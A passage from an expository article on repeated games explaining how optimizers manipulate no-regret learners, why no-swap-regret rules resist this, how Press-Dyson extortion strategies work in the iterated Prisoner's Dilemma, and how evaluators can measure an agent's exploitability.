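Mid has a very low total after the first half. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the best reply, but its total takes the rest of the game to recover. The optimizer earns 0.9 per round instead of zero. In the original proof, the learner's 0.1 shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, and the optimizer's average approaches 1.

The learner earns zero overall, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. An evaluator who froze the agents in the first half would also measure an ordinary gap of zero, because Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium. If the agents were frozen in the last 450 rounds instead, the learner could gain 1 by switching to Mid.

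Swap regret does reveal the problem. The learner would have earned 450 more, or 0.45 per round over the whole game, if it had played Mid in every round where it played Right.

### Rules that resist manipulation

An optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. The rounds can be grouped by the learner's action. In any group that makes up a substantial share of the game, that action must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the group, or the learner would have gained a lot by swapping it for a better one. The optimizer's average payoff in the group is therefore close to what it could get by announcing a fixed strategy, so it can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most a vanishing amount.

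Deng and colleagues show that ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in constant-sum games and in any game where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, no external regret implies no swap regret.

Outside these cases, swap regret determines whether an optimizer can exploit a learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learning rule does not keep swap regret low, there is a game in which an optimizer can beat its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that an optimizer facing a single no-regret learner gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy over time if and only if the learner has no swap regret. No-swap-regret rules are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule does better in the long run against every possible optimizer.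 Some classic no-regret rules in the follow-the-regularized-leader family, which includes multiplicative weights, are not Pareto-optimal.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can extract almost all the gains from trade from a buyer who uses a mean-based learning algorithm.

Resisting manipulation doesn't guarantee a good payoff. In Chicken, if one driver always drives straight, any no-regret learner facing it will learn to swerve, so the stubborn driver earns about 4 and the learner about 1. The stubborn driver gets its Stackelberg value, the learner has no swap regret, and their resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

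The protection also weakens when several agents learn at once. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers who use pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from them. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. The sellers could act as a single learner if they could share private random numbers, but competitors may not trust one another enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

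Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness. The sellers must all follow the prescribed algorithms, know one another's payoffs (but not the owner's), and compute a Nash equilibrium of a related game in every round. The paper proves that no polynomial-time no-regret algorithms can provide joint protection in all games unless randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem efficiently.

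### Extortion

A fixed strategy can also exploit a learner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that remember only the last round yet force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs. An "extortioner" with a factor of 3 ensures that its payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as the victim's does:

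$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

One such strategy for the earlier payoffs is:

| Last round | $(u_X - 1) - 3(u_Y - 1)$ | Extortioner cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the relationship with determinants, but the table also shows why it holds. Each entry in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus 1/26 of the entry in the middle column. These additions must average zero over a long game, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The middle column therefore averages zero too, whatever the victim does.

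The victim can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much. Its best response is to always cooperate, and when it does, its deviation gain is zero. The extortioner then cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, so the victim earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner earns 41/11, or about 3.73.

The extortioner's strategy is not a best response. Against a player that always cooperates, it could defect every time and earn 5, a gain of 14/11, or about 1.27. The profile is therefore not an equilibrium, but anyone who treated a larger deviation gain as a sign of weakness would judge the extortioner to be the weaker player. If the extortioner did defect every time, a victim that kept learning would probably start defecting too.

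Press and Dyson simulated victims that adjusted their strategies in small steps to raise their own payoffs. With an extortion factor of 5, every run ended with the extortioner earning its maximum of 3.94 per round and the victim earning 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. A victim can refuse by always defecting, which reduces both players' payoffs to 1. With a factor of 3, refusing lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73, but it helps the victim only if the extortioner responds by demanding less.

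Extortion does less well in a population because extortioners also meet one another. If each of two extortioners enforces a surplus three times the other's, both can only earn 1. Tit-for-tat enforces equal payoffs, so an extortioner also earns 1 against it.

In a population of extortioners with a factor of 3 and unconditional cooperators, neither type takes over, because each earns more than the other when it is rare. A lone extortioner earns 3.73 while the cooperators around it earn 3, and a lone cooperator among extortioners earns 1.91 while they earn 1. The two types earn the same when 4/9 of the population are extortioners.

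Models with many more strategies support the same conclusion. When evolution can act on every strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selection disproportionately favours generous strategies over extortionate ones. *Outlearning extortioners* makes the related argument that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

Extortion may work better against individual people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against extortionate and generous programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. An extortionate program that does well against individual people could still do badly once many others use it.

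### Learning rules as strategies

A learning rule tells an agent what to do after every possible history, so it is itself a strategy for the repeated game. Let $U_i(A)$ be player i's average payoff over T rounds when the players use the rules $A = (A_1, \ldots, A_n)$. The deviation gain over learning rules is

$$\delta_i(A) = \max_{A'} U_i(A', A_{-i}) - U_i(A).$$

In the 1,000-round example, an optimizer that tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom every round earns at most zero on average. It could earn 0.9 per round by switching to the two-part schedule, so its deviation gain over learning rules is at least 0.9. Against that schedule, the learner could earn 550 in total by playing Left for the first half and Mid for the second, so its deviation gain is 0.55 per round.

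A narrower measure is how much an optimizer can gain by varying its play over time instead of using its best fixed strategy. Collina and colleagues call a set of learning rules jointly non-manipulable if this gain vanishes in long games, whatever the optimizer's payoffs. An evaluator who knows the optimizer's payoffs can calculate the gain for one game, but a small gain there doesn't show that the rules are safe in others.

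To find the optimizer's best play, the evaluator has to include the learner's internal state in the game, as with the opponents with memory discussed earlier. For a mean-based learner with N actions, that state is the running total for each action, and only the N − 1 differences between totals matter. In the example, these are the leads of Left and Mid over Right. Each round of Top changes them by 0.1 and −1, and each round of Bottom by −1 and 1. The optimizer changes these leads until the learner plays Right, then collects 2 per round until Mid's total catches up with Right's.

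Deng and colleagues show that, for optimizers that fix their schedule in advance, the best schedule solves a control problem of this kind. They conjecture that it needs at most N steps or a repeating pattern of at most N steps, but leave open how to compute the schedule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* reports that optimizing the full course of play against a specified learner can be computationally hard.

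The calculation is much easier if the learner has no swap regret. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) describes a learning rule by its "menu", the set of long-run records of play that an optimizer can bring about. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, which a polynomial number of linear constraints can describe. In the example, the constraints are that none of the six ways of replacing one of the learner's actions with another would have raised its payoff. A linear program can then find the optimizer's best long-run payoff, which is zero here, without simulating the learner.

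For a neural network that updates its weights during play, the evaluator will probably have to train an exploiter. Each training episode must cover a whole learning run, and the evaluator must then restore the learner to its original state. With 1,000 rounds per run, 10,000 episodes take 10 million rounds of play, plus the learner's own updates. As with frozen victims, the exploiter's gain is only a lower bound, and a longer run may allow a manipulation that takes more than 1,000 rounds to benefit the exploiter.
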